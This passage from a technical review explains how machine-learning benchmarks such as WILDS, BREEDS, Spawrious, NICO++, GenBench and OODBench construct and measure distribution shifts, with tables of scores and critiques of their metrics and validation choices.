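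Naming the wrong attribute may be worse than naming none. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than for the other. Researchers resampled the data by sex, but this did not fix the problem. Later work found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model had used as signs of disease. On test data balanced for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

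Alloula and colleagues imitated this case with datasets in which an artefact matches the label in 95% of examples from one subgroup and 80% from the other. The label is equally common in both subgroups, so the normalised mutual information between subgroup and label is zero, while between artefact and label it is 0.46. A developer who had recorded only the subgroup would conclude that the data contain no spurious correlation. When Alloula and colleagues trained models using different choices of groups, some choices gave worse results than plain ERM. They add that developers often group by common attributes, such as sex, because only those are annotated.

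## How benchmark suites turn the types into tests

After naming the relevant attributes, the makers of a benchmark choose what to keep out of the training data, how to score a model, and which data researchers may use to tune it. Each of these choices can change the type of shift, even if the underlying pictures or records stay the same.

### New sources and new proportions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) adapts ten datasets from real applications such as wildlife monitoring and cancer diagnosis. It treats each dataset as a mixture of domains whose proportions change, as Yang and colleagues do with groups. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but in a different proportion. These two types describe how the training and test domains are related, but don't specify which probabilities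 change. For instance, a new wildlife camera differs from the old ones in lighting, vegetation and how often each animal walks past.

The table shows six of the ten datasets. The scores are for ERM with the standard networks of the time, and the comparison score estimates how well the model would do without the shift.

| Dataset and task | Test data | Metric | Comparison score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
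| iWildCam, animal species | New cameras | F1 averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | A new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| GlobalWheat, heads of wheat | New countries | Accuracy averaged over photo sessions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | The same demographic groups | Accuracy on the worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | Later years, same regions | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
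| Amazon, star ratings | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |

The F1 score accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, and averaging it over species gives rare animals as much weight as common ones. FMoW's test images come from new years but the same regions as the training images, so the split alone would test domain generalisation. Scoring models on their worst region adds a test of subpopulation shift.

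The largest gap is in CivilComments, and it comes entirely from the metric. Both numbers are for the same model on the same test comments, but the first is its average score and the second is its score on the group where it does worst.

For the other datasets, the size of the gap depends on how researchers obtain the comparison score. They usually test the model on fresh data from the training domains, but Koh and colleagues point out that this can exaggerate the effect of a shift. They train their wheat detector on images of European fields and test it on images of North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads are harder to count there for any model, including one trained on those fields. Koh and colleagues therefore keep the test images fixed and add some images from the test countries to the training data, which raises the score from 49.6% to 63.3%. This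 precaution matters less for iWildCam, because they randomly divided many cameras between training and test. The Camelyon17 figures in the table lack this control, so part of that gap could arise because images from the test hospital are harder to classify.

Koh and colleagues also limited WILDS to datasets where accuracy fell substantially. They left out several realistic shifts, such as driving scenes from new locations and restaurant reviews from new users, because standard models still performed well on them. Since WILDS contains only hard cases, its average gap is a poor guide to how much a typical shift matters. Its datasets are still in use. Ye and colleagues rescored one of them, Camelyon17, with the revised formula from *OoDBench+*, which appeared in 2026.

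### Holding out subclasses

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, found a way to create new subpopulations without collecting any new pictures. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog. If the label is simply "dog", a model can learn from poodles and terriers and then face Dalmatians. The construction has three steps:

1. Arrange the ImageNet classes in a tree, from broad categories down to individual classes.
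2. Choose a level of the tree and use the categories at that level as the new labels.
3. Pick the same number of ImageNet classes for each label, and divide them at random between training and test.

ImageNet's classes are organised by the WordNet hierarchy, which groups words by meaning rather than objects by appearance. It puts umbrellas with roofs, for example, because both are coverings. Its branches also vary in size, and the "dog" branch is 25 times as large as the "cat" branch. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand and then built four tasks, ranging from Entity-13, with 13 broad labels such as "mammal" and 20 ImageNet classes for each, to Living-17, with 17 narrower labels such as "bear" and four classes for each.

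Because all the pictures come from one dataset, differences in collection methods can hardly explain a drop in accuracy. The test half is also unlikely to be systematically harder, because the division is random. But a new subclass might be so unlike the old ones that nobody could be expected to recognise it. To check this, Santurkar and colleagues showed people training pictures from two unnamed categories and asked them to sort test pictures into the two groups. People did almost as well on new subclasses as on familiar ones, whereas the accuracy of standard networks fell by more than 30% in most cases. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they chose between two categories at a time while the networks chose among at least 13, and because most people who see unlabelled poodles will realise that the category is "dog".

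The term "subpopulation shift" means different things in different suites, which can confuse readers. Santurkar and colleagues use it for the shift in BREEDS, which keeps the test groups out of training, but in WILDS the term requires every test group to appear in training. Yang and colleagues list Living-17, a BREEDS dataset, under attribute generalisation.

Pretraining can also make the split ineffective, because a network with ordinary ImageNet weights has already learned to tell the "unseen" subclasses apart. Presumably for this reason, Yang and colleagues train from scratch on Living-17, although they start from pretrained weights for their other photographic datasets. Training from scratch probably contributes to ERM's low score of 27.7% in the worst group.

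### Controlling the background

Real photographs rarely come in the exact proportions a researcher wants, so *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses pictures generated with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. Another model captioned the pictures, and the team discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". The remaining 152,064 pictures show four breeds of dog in front of six backgrounds.

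The suite has two designs. In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own typical background in training and appears against another breed's background at test. In the many-to-many design, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share two others, and the pairs swap backgrounds at test. The table shows the "easy" version of each design, with the two training environments pooled in equal amounts.

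| Breed | One-to-one, training | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 92% desert, 8% beach | Dirt | Dirt, jungle | Snow, beach |
| Dachshund | 92% jungle, 8% beach | Snow | Dirt, jungle | Snow, beach |
| Labrador | 92% dirt, 8% beach | Desert | Snow, beach | Dirt, jungle |
| Corgi | 92% snow, 8% beach | Jungle | Snow, beach | Dirt, jungle |

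In the one-to-one design, each breed's typical background appears in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. As in Colored MNIST, methods such as IRM can use this difference as evidence that the background is unreliable. A model that still relies on the background will classify a bulldog on dirt as a labrador.

In the many-to-many design, the background narrows the choice to two breeds during training, so the model still has to use the dog's appearance to choose between them. In the test images, the background is always one that was paired with the wrong two breeds.

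By the formulas of Ye and colleagues (2022), the one-to-one design has a correlation shift of 0.96 and a diversity shift of 0.04, because the beach background does not appear in the test data. The many-to-many design has a correlation shift of exactly 1 in its easy, medium and hard versions, which differ only in which backgrounds go with which breeds. Yet a ResNet-50 trained by ERM scored 83.8% on the easy version, 53.1% on the medium one and 58.7% on the hard one. Correlation shift therefore leaves out something important, perhaps how easily the network learns each background compared with each breed. Lynch and colleagues named the levels based on ERM's performance, but the names match the order of the scores only for the smaller ResNet-18, not for ResNet-50.

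### Pure shifts in graphs

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the classical types to graphs, which are networks of nodes and links such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It used 17 attributes across 11 datasets and made three splits for each attribute, 51 in total: one with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift. Because the dataset and attribute stay fixed while the type of shift changes, the comparison is much cleaner than one between PACS and Colored MNIST.

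*Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) uses six GOOD datasets. In one, each graph consists of a small motif that determines the label and a larger base that doesn't. In the covariate version of this dataset, the bases are wheels, trees and ladders in training, stars in validation and paths at test. Another dataset represents sentences as graphs and splits them by length, with 1 to 7 nodes in training and 15 to 56 at test. That split is a pure covariate shift only if length has no bearing on whether a sentence is positive or negative.

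*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) objects that GOOD can isolate one type of shift only in synthetic graphs or by adding artificial features to real ones. The paper instead proposes splitting graphs by their structure without trying to separate the two types, an approach that works for any dataset.

Whether the concept-shift versions contain concept shift also depends on what counts as the input. According to the same critique, Gui and colleagues create concept shift by adding a spurious correlation with the label. If a motif fully determines the label, a correlation between base and label can't change $p(y\mid x)$ for the whole graph. It changes only the label probabilities given the base alone, as with the grass in the cows and camels example.

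### Splits in tables

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, chose 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from real records and split each by a variable that could plausibly differ in deployment. Unlike GOOD, their benchmark does not isolate individual types of shift, because they expect nearly every real shift to be an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift. The table shows the gap in accuracy between training and test domains for the better of two tuned decision-tree methods.

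| Task | Split by | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Will a student's next answer be correct? | School | 34.5 |
| Will a borrower repay a home-equity loan? | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Does a college have a low completion rate? | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Has a person been diagnosed with diabetes? | Race | 4.5 |
| Does a worker earn at least $56,000? | Region | 1.3 |

These gaps compare accuracy on two different populations, which is the method that Koh and colleagues warn about. If 10% of people in the training domains and 20% in the test domain have a disease, a model that always predicts "healthy" will be 90% accurate in the training domains and 80% accurate in the test domain. Its accuracy drops by ten points even though it has learned nothing that could fail to transfer. This problem is especially likely in the loan task, because splitting borrowers by credit risk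 almost certainly changes the share who repay.

Only ten of TableShift's 15 tasks have more than one training domain, so researchers can't use the other five to test methods like IRM, which need at least two. Like WILDS, TableShift includes only tasks with a clear performance gap. Nastl and Hardt's study of causal features reuses some TableShift tasks, such as diabetes diagnosis across racial groups, and Reddy and colleagues used tasks from that study again in 2025.

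### Scoring a benchmark for covariate and concept shift

Zhang, He and colleagues asked in *NICO++* what kind of shift a good benchmark should contain. Their dataset has about 232,000 photographs in 80 categories. All the categories share ten contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, and each category has ten more of its own.

They measure covariate shift by looking for two models, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that disagree much more on one set of inputs than on the other:

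$$M_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\ell(h_1(x),h_2(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(h_1(x),h_2(x))\big]\Big|$$

If $H$ contains every possible function and $\ell$ counts disagreements, this equals $\frac{1}{2}\int|p_{\text{train}}(x)-p_{\text{test}}(x)|\,dx$. For concept shift, they compare the labelling rules of the two domains, once on the training inputs and once on the test inputs. $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$ is the smaller of the two average differences and $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}$ the larger. Together the measures confine the test error to a range:

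$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}-M_{\text{cov}}-\text{training error}\;\le\;\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+M_{\text{cov}}+M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$$

If the lower limit is high, every model that fits the training data must do badly on the test data, so the benchmark can't distinguish good methods from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should have a large covariate shift and a small concept shift.

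| Dataset | $M_{\text{cov}}$ | $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$ | $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}$ | $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}-M_{\text{cov}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 0.212 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 0.310 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 | 0.267 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 0.267 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 | −0.146 |

NICO++ has by far the lowest concept shift. Its estimated covariate shift is the highest, but the difference from PACS is well within the margin of error.

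The estimation method probably inflates the concept shift scores. A giraffe in PACS is labelled a giraffe in every style, so a large change in the labelling rule would be odd. Zhang and colleagues approximate the two labelling rules with two networks, one trained on the training domains and one on the test domains. A network trained on photographs will mislabel many sketches, and the measure counts those mistakes as concept shift. This is a practical example of Chen and Xia's objection that the training distribution doesn't determine labels for inputs it never contains.

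Results on PACS support this reading. If the scores are error rates, the lower limit implies that a model's training and test errors on PACS add up to at least 21%. OpenCLIP, which was pretrained on captioned web images, averages 97.0% over the four styles. Its error rates for all four styles therefore add up to 12%, so its training and test errors can't add up to 21%, however the styles are divided between training and test. The inequality is a theorem, so either the estimates are wrong or the set $H$ behind them was too narrow to include models like OpenCLIP. A low score for concept shift may then mean mainly that ordinary networks already transfer well between the contexts of NICO++.

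The recommendation is also debatable. A suite that avoids concept shift will contain few reversed correlations like the one in Colored MNIST, but Ye and colleagues want every new method tested on both of their types of shift.

### One family of pictures, several types

The NICO split of Ye and colleagues uses pictures from the smaller predecessor of NICO++ and has only two labels, "animal" and "vehicle". Snow and beach have identical counts, as do forest and grass, so the table gives the number of pictures per context for each pair:

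| Environment | Animals, snow and beach | Vehicles, snow and beach | Animals, forest and grass | Vehicles, forest and grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | 10 | 400 | 400 | 10 |
| Second training set | 20 | 390 | 390 | 20 |
| Validation set | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Test set | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

The two labels are equally common in every environment, and so are the four contexts. The split has no class or attribute imbalance by Yang and colleagues' measures. The normalised mutual information between context and label in the training data is 0.52, which indicates a strong correlation.

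Yang and colleagues used NICO++ to make a very different test. For each combination of 60 objects and six contexts, they set aside 25 pictures for validation and 50 for testing, and trained on the rest. The test set is therefore nearly balanced, while the training groups range from 811 pictures to none. They tag the dataset with attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalisation, but not with spurious correlations, and the normalised mutual information is only 0.04.

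The imbalance tags are applied loosely. The normalised entropy of the classes is 0.98, yet MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset with a lower value of 0.97, isn't tagged for class imbalance.

NICO and NICO++ contain different pictures, so comparing them doesn't by itself prove that the split determines the type of shift. But Zhang and colleagues also split NICO++ itself in different ways. Their standard test removes two of the same six contexts from training, so the test contexts are new for every object. In two other tests, each category gets its own training and test contexts. In the "random" version, a context can go with one category in training and another at test, which creates spurious correlations. In the "compositional" version, the most common training contexts never occur at test, so they can't mislead the model in this way. ERM scored 74.2% on the random version and 78.0% on the compositional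 one.

The choice of metric widens the differences. Zhang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 77.1% for ERM in their standard test, while Yang and colleagues report 35.0% for the worst group in theirs. Some of that gap is due to chance. With about 360 groups of 50 test pictures each, a model that was truly 80% accurate on every group would typically score about 62% on its lowest-scoring group.

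### Holding out one environment at a time

The usual score on PACS is an average over four held-out styles, so it doesn't describe any single model. ERM's 85.5%, for example, averages the scores of networks trained on four different sets of styles. Zhang and colleagues object that a deployed model has to cope with many new conditions, not one, so they hold out two contexts at a time to see how much accuracy varies between conditions. Their design only partly solves the problem, because the 4.4-point spread they report for ERM covers six contexts and three separately trained models.

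Rotating the test environment can also change the amount of shift, as the three environments of Colored MNIST show.

| Test environment | Agreement in pooled training data | Agreement at test | Correlation shift, 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Second | 45% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Third | 85% | 10% | 0.75 |

When the first environment is the test set, colour is useless for prediction in the pooled training data, so ERM gains nothing by relying on it. Only the third case tests the failure the dataset was designed to test, and it makes up a third of the DomainBed average.

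### What the validation data reveal

A researcher trains many versions of a model and keeps one, and which one can depend on the data used to choose. In the NICO split of Ye and colleagues, for example, the choice might be between two models. The first uses only the background, and predicts "animal" for forest and grass and "vehicle" for snow and beach. The second recognises the object itself with 85% accuracy in every context.

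| Data used to choose | Background model | Object model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 96% | 85% |
| The balanced validation set | 50% | 85% |
| Data like the test set | 10% | 85% |

Validating on held-out training data would lead the researcher to choose the wrong model. The balanced validation set leads to the right choice without using any test pictures, but building a set without the correlation required already knowing that the background was misleading.

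For validation, Lynch and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues allow only held-out data from the training domains. In Spawrious, all methods score 98% to 99% on such data, so validation scores barely differ between models whose test scores differ widely. Koh and colleagues provide a separate validation set with its own shift, such as photographs from a third group of cameras, or satellite images from 2013 to 2015, between training data that end in 2012 and test data that begin in 2016. Validating on such a set helps select models that cope with change in general, provided that the validation shift resembles the test shift.

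The rule for choosing a model matters as well as the data. Yang and colleagues compared several rules that don't require recorded attributes with an ideal choice based on the test results. On average over 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 10.2 points below the ideal when they picked the model with the highest overall accuracy, and 2.4 points below when they picked the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which one class is much rarer than the other, the gaps were 30.9 and 0.4 points.

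Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from choosing models with validation data that resembles the test data instead of the training data. For ERM, the gain was 2.7 points on PACS and 3.6 on VLCS, but only 0.4 on NICO++. They attribute the small gain on NICO++ to its low concept shift. Its size may also help, since it has more than 20 times as many pictures as PACS, though DomainNet is even larger and its results vary more between training runs. On PACS and VLCS, the choice of validation data can therefore make a bigger difference than the one point that separated the best specialised methods from ERM in most of the DomainBed averages.

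## Classifying shifts for language models and other large pretrained models

The makers of PACS and NICO knew which pictures a model would train on, so they could say which styles or backgrounds would be new to it. This is much harder for large pretrained models, which first learn from an enormous general collection, such as text or captioned pictures from the web. A developer may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, or just give it written instructions, called a prompt.

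Every scheme in the earlier sections compares a training distribution with a test distribution. If a company keeps its pretraining data secret, outsiders can't tell whether sketches, for example, were absent from the data (an unseen data shift), rare (low-data drift) or as common as in the test data. They also can't use Ye and colleagues' estimator, which needs samples from both environments, or compute importance weights, which divide by the training probability. Publishing the data helps only partly, because nobody can look through hundreds of millions of pictures.

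### The five axes of GenBench

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) proposed GenBench, a taxonomy for natural language processing that allows for this ignorance. It classifies whole experiments, and the type of shift is one of its five axes.

The first axis is the motivation for the experiment. Practical studies examine where a model can be used, and cognitive studies test whether it generalises as people do. Intrinsic studies test whether the model has learned the intended task, and fairness studies test whether it works for different groups of people.

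The second axis is the type of generalisation, with six values:

- *Compositional*: the model must interpret new combinations of familiar elements.
- *Structural*: it must handle new grammatical forms, such as the plural of an invented word.
- *Across tasks*, *across languages* and *across domains*: a domain here is a kind of text, such as fiction or telephone calls.
- *Robustness*: it must ignore accidental patterns in the training data. In some datasets where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, for instance, a negation in the second sentence gives the answer away.

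The third axis is the type of shift. "Covariate shift" has its usual meaning, but "label shift" means that $p(y\mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same, which most authors call concept shift. "Full shift" means that both change. Label shift in the classical sense has no category of its own. A disease becoming more common, for example, changes both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$, so it would count as a full shift. Hupkes and colleagues add "multiple shifts" for experiments with more than one shift, and "assumed shift" for experiments whose authors claim to test generalisation without checking how the test data differ from the training data.

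The fourth axis is the source of the shift. Hupkes and colleagues imagine a base distribution that covers all the data in an experiment, and a property $\tau$ of each example, such as the length of a sentence. A rule $f$ then selects the examples for each stage:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y)=p_{\text{base}}\big(x,y\mid f_{\text{train}}(\tau)=\text{true}\big),\qquad p_{\text{test}}(x,y)=p_{\text{base}}\big(x,y\mid f_{\text{test}}(\tau)=\text{true}\big)$$

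The four possible sources of shift differ in how much the experimenter controls. In a naturally occurring shift, such as one between two newspapers, the experimenter controls neither the data nor the rule that splits it. An experimenter who splits an existing collection by sentence length controls only the rule. In a generated shift, one side is natural and the experimenter constructs the other, usually the test set. In a fully generated dataset, the experimenter controls both the data and the rule.

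The last axis is the locus, meaning the stages between which the shift occurs. It can lie between training and test data, between fine-tuning and test data, between pretraining and further training, between pretraining and test data, or in several of these places.

### One experiment on all five axes

In 2018 Michel and Neubig tested translation models trained on standard written text on noisy posts from an internet platform. Hupkes and colleagues describe this as a practical study of generalisation across domains. The other three classifications in the table follow from their definitions, assuming a model without pretraining. The last column covers the hypothetical case in which someone asks a modern language model to translate the same posts.

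| Axis | Model trained on standard text | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical | Practical |
| Generalisation | Across domains | Across domains, if the posts are new to it |
| Type of shift | Covariate | Assumed |
| Source | Naturally occurring | Naturally occurring |
| Locus | Training to test | Pretraining to test |

The posts are the same in both columns, but in the second the experimenter doesn't know whether there is a shift, because the pretraining data of a model trained on the web probably includes a lot of noisy text, perhaps even these posts.

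Even the label "covariate" in the first column is partly a convention. Hupkes and colleagues count a change of domain as covariate shift if the task stays the same, although they acknowledge that $p(y\mid x)$ may change as well. In their example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

This example also shows how a prompt can remove a concept shift. If the input is only the sentence, its correct label depends on the product, so moving from software to mascara changes $p(y\mid x)$. If the input begins with "mascara review", the two cases are different inputs, and each can have its own label. Naming the task in the prompt can also remove a concept shift, since a sentence can be negative in sentiment without being toxic. As in the cows and camels example, the amount of concept shift depends on what the input includes. But someone has to notice the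 change and mention it in the prompt. If a website tightens its definition of a toxic comment and its staff don't update the prompt, the concept shift remains.

### What researchers were testing

Hupkes and colleagues used the taxonomy to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers. They chose papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, that mention generalising or generalisation in the title or abstract.

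Practical motivations were by far the most common, while only 3% of the studies were about fairness. More than 30% tested generalisation across domains. Almost half used naturally occurring shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. More than a fifth of the practically motivated studies relied on artificial splits or fully generated data, so it is unclear how much they show about practice. The search terms affect some of these figures. For example, the review probably missed some studies of transfer between languages, because they often use the term "transfer" instead of "generalisation".

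The vast majority of experiments concerned covariate shift. But the convention about domains counts many uncertain cases as covariate shift, so this doesn't show that $p(y\mid x)$ is usually stable in language data. Hupkes and colleagues say that it is usually impossible to estimate the difference between two natural distributions.

Most important for pretrained models, the share of assumed shifts had grown over the preceding five years. Most occurred where researchers tested a pretrained model without further training. Hupkes and colleagues blame large training collections, many of them private, and call the trend a move in the wrong direction. One of their examples is BIG-bench, a large set of language tasks. Its makers designed some of the tasks to measure generalisation, but the training data of the models they tested were not public.

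They suggest learning from experiments on people, because psychologists can't inspect everything an adult has read either. Psychologists get around this by using invented words, which a participant has almost certainly never inflected before. This is less reliable with language models, because their training data may include published lists of the invented words.

### Is a sketch new to CLIP?

Controlling a model's pretraining is a more direct way to find out what it can do with unfamiliar data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this for CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP performs much better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet do. Earlier work had traced this advantage to CLIP's training data, not to the captions or the number of pictures, but had not established what about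 the data helped.

One suspected reason for CLIP's good performance was that its training data contained copies of the test pictures. In a 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and others removed training pictures that closely resembled the test sets, and CLIP still did well. But removing a particular sketch of a dog leaves thousands of other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contain the test pictures or near-copies, from domain contamination, where they contain other pictures in the same style.

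They worked with LAION-200M, a public collection of about 200 million captioned web pictures from which near-duplicates had already been removed, and filtered it as follows:

1. Label 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand, along with 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. Pictures with fine, realistic texture count as "natural", and those with flat or simplified texture as "renditions". Mixed cases are "ambiguous".
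2. Train classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and keep 3,000 each for validation and testing.
3. Set a strict threshold, so that 98% of the validation pictures a classifier accepts really belong to its category.
4. Apply the classifiers to the whole collection.

This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. At this threshold, the classifier for natural pictures recognises only about 41% of them, so most are left out. The table gives the share of renditions under the strict threshold, which is a lower bound, and under the ordinary one.

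| Training collection | Pictures | Renditions, strict | Renditions, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M without pictures resembling the test sets | 187.5 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |

By the strict count, LAION-200M has about 3,000 times as many renditions as ImageNet. The earlier clean-up had removed 12 million pictures but left about three quarters of the renditions.

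When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on LAION-Natural alone, it did significantly worse on renditions. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise comes from seeing the test styles in training, and that the old difficulty with new styles remains. They also trained models on controlled mixtures of natural images and renditions, and found that learning from one style helps somewhat with the other.

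LAION-Natural isn't perfectly clean. In the test portion of the hand-labelled pictures, 95% of those the classifier accepted were natural. At that rate, the collection would still contain nearly three million other pictures, though many may be ambiguous rather than outright drawings. A perfectly clean collection might therefore have produced a larger drop.

These results change how the shift should be classified. Sketches have a new attribute value for a network trained only on photographs. CLIP trained on LAION-200M has already seen renditions, so a test made up entirely of them only makes a familiar style more common. Importance weighting is impossible when a style is absent from the training data, but here it would need weights of roughly 7 to 13. OpenCLIP's high score on PACS is therefore weak evidence that pretrained models can handle styles they have never seen.

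Several of the test sets, including ImageNet-R, are also mixed, with at least 5% of their pictures belonging to the opposite category. Styles that occur in both datasets don't count towards diversity shift, so this mixing, together with the few renditions in ImageNet, may help to explain why Ye and colleagues measured so little diversity shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-R.

### How OODBench picks its questions

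Retraining a model on filtered data is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for a private model. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to identify unfamiliar items without access to the training data. Their benchmark tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It is unrelated to Ye and colleagues' OoD-Bench.

The pictures come from four existing datasets. COCO and LVIS contain everyday scenes, while nuScenes and Cityscapes contain street scenes for self-driving cars. Most of the objects are common things such as books and cars. Lin and colleagues count an object as out of distribution if it is peripheral to the scene, like a book at the back of a living room, or has an unusual form, like a skateboard shaped like a cake.

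To find such objects automatically, they use CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each picture matches the name of an object in it. A scoring model flags the object if the score $S(x,c)$ for picture $x$ and category $c$ is below a threshold, set at 0.05, or if some other category scores higher:

$$S(x,c)<0.05\qquad\text{or}\qquad S(x,c)<\max_{c'\neq c}S(x,c')$$

Objects that only one of the two models flags go into a "simple" set, and those that both flag go into a "hard" set. People check a sample. The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Each object gets two opposite questions, whether it is in the picture and whether it is absent, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

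| Model | Ordinary items | One scorer flags the object | Both scorers flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

All ten models in the study were 22 to 33 points less accurate on the hard set than on ordinary items. Lin and colleagues report that every model's accuracy declines steadily from ordinary to simple to hard, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard set than on the simple one. These models are all several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

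GPT-4o also became more likely to miss things. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the share it answered correctly (its recall) fell from 95.7% to 71.0%. Lin and colleagues point out that this kind of error is especially dangerous in a self-driving car, which has to notice every pedestrian.

Larger models did not reliably do better. The two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL beat the seven-billion-parameter version on the hard items from three of the four datasets.

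### Shift or difficulty?

A low score on OODBench could mean that the items differ from the training data, or simply that they are hard. The theoretical argument for the criterion doesn't settle this. If a model like CLIP is trained perfectly, its score is

$$f^*(x,c)=\tau\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c)}+b(x)$$

where $\tau$ is now a constant and $b(x)$ depends only on the picture. A low score therefore means that the picture does little to make the word more likely in a caption. It doesn't mean that the picture is rare. Street scenes with a tiny traffic light in the distance may be among the most common pictures in the training data, yet their captions seldom mention the light.

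The first of Lin and colleagues' three further arguments concerns open models whose makers list their training data. They applied the same criterion to COCO's training pictures and checked whether the text that accompanied each picture in a model's training data ever mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of 50 models, they could be confident that it did in at most 5% of cases. But even if the text for one picture left out a book, the model may have learned about books from many other pictures. The 50 models also come from only about 14 families, and models in the same family often share training data, so the results are far from 50 independent pieces of evidence.

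The same analysis also contains a contrary result. To extend the conclusion from COCO's training pictures to the validation pictures in the benchmark, Lin and colleagues show that the flagged objects have statistically equivalent distributions in the two sets. Since these models trained on COCO, the COCO part of the benchmark resembles pictures they have already seen, except that every question is now about an object that captions tend to omit.

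The second argument concerns private models such as GPT-4o. Their accuracy falls about as much as that of two open models, so Lin and colleagues infer that the items are also out of distribution for the private models. This inference is circular, because hard items from a familiar distribution would also lower accuracy.

For their third argument, Lin and colleagues compared OODBench directly with a set of hard items. They used an object detector, YOLOv8, to select 2,641 objects in COCO that were difficult for it. Only 206 of these were among the 5,079 hard objects in the COCO part of OODBench, or about 4% of the OODBench objects. The two sets also affected models differently. Gemini lost 6 points on the detector's set and 25 on OODBench's, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 33 on the detector's set and 15 on OODBench's. Across nine models, the losses varied less on OODBench, which Lin and colleagues take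 as a sign of a genuine shift.

OODBench may still be a list of things that are hard for CLIP and BLIP-2, although the comparison shows that it is not such a list for YOLOv8. Tiny objects are difficult for almost any model, so we would expect difficulty to cause similar losses too. Some of the tested models, including LLaVA-NeXT, also use a version of CLIP to process pictures, so they may have the same weaknesses.

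Results from the individual datasets also suggest difficulty. On the hard items from LVIS, which has very detailed categories, GPT-4o scored 41.7% and Gemini 35.2%. A model scores below 50% only if it denies fairly consistently, in both phrasings, that an object is there. The object may be too small or ambiguous to recognise, or the annotation may be wrong. Human scores on the same questions, like those Santurkar and colleagues collected for BREEDS, would help distinguish these cases.

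Changing the prompt alone can also recover some of the loss. When Lin and colleagues asked Gemini to reason step by step, its accuracy on the hard set rose from 63.5% to 73.5%. But the same request lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items from 92.0% to 78.1%, so it is not a general remedy.

The ordinary items may also be an unsuitable baseline. Lin and colleagues made them by pairing pictures and categories at random and leaving out the flagged pairs. If the remaining pairs include categories that don't appear in the picture, many ordinary questions only require a model to confirm, for example, that there is no giraffe in a kitchen, which is easier than finding a half-hidden book.

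The criterion seems to measure mainly how prominent and typical an object is. Testing for a shift would require changing the training data and keeping the questions fixed, as Koh and colleagues did with pictures of wheat. If a model trained on captions that list background objects did much better, the old captions would have caused the earlier failures. If it still failed, the objects are probably hard to see.

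### Old types in new proposals

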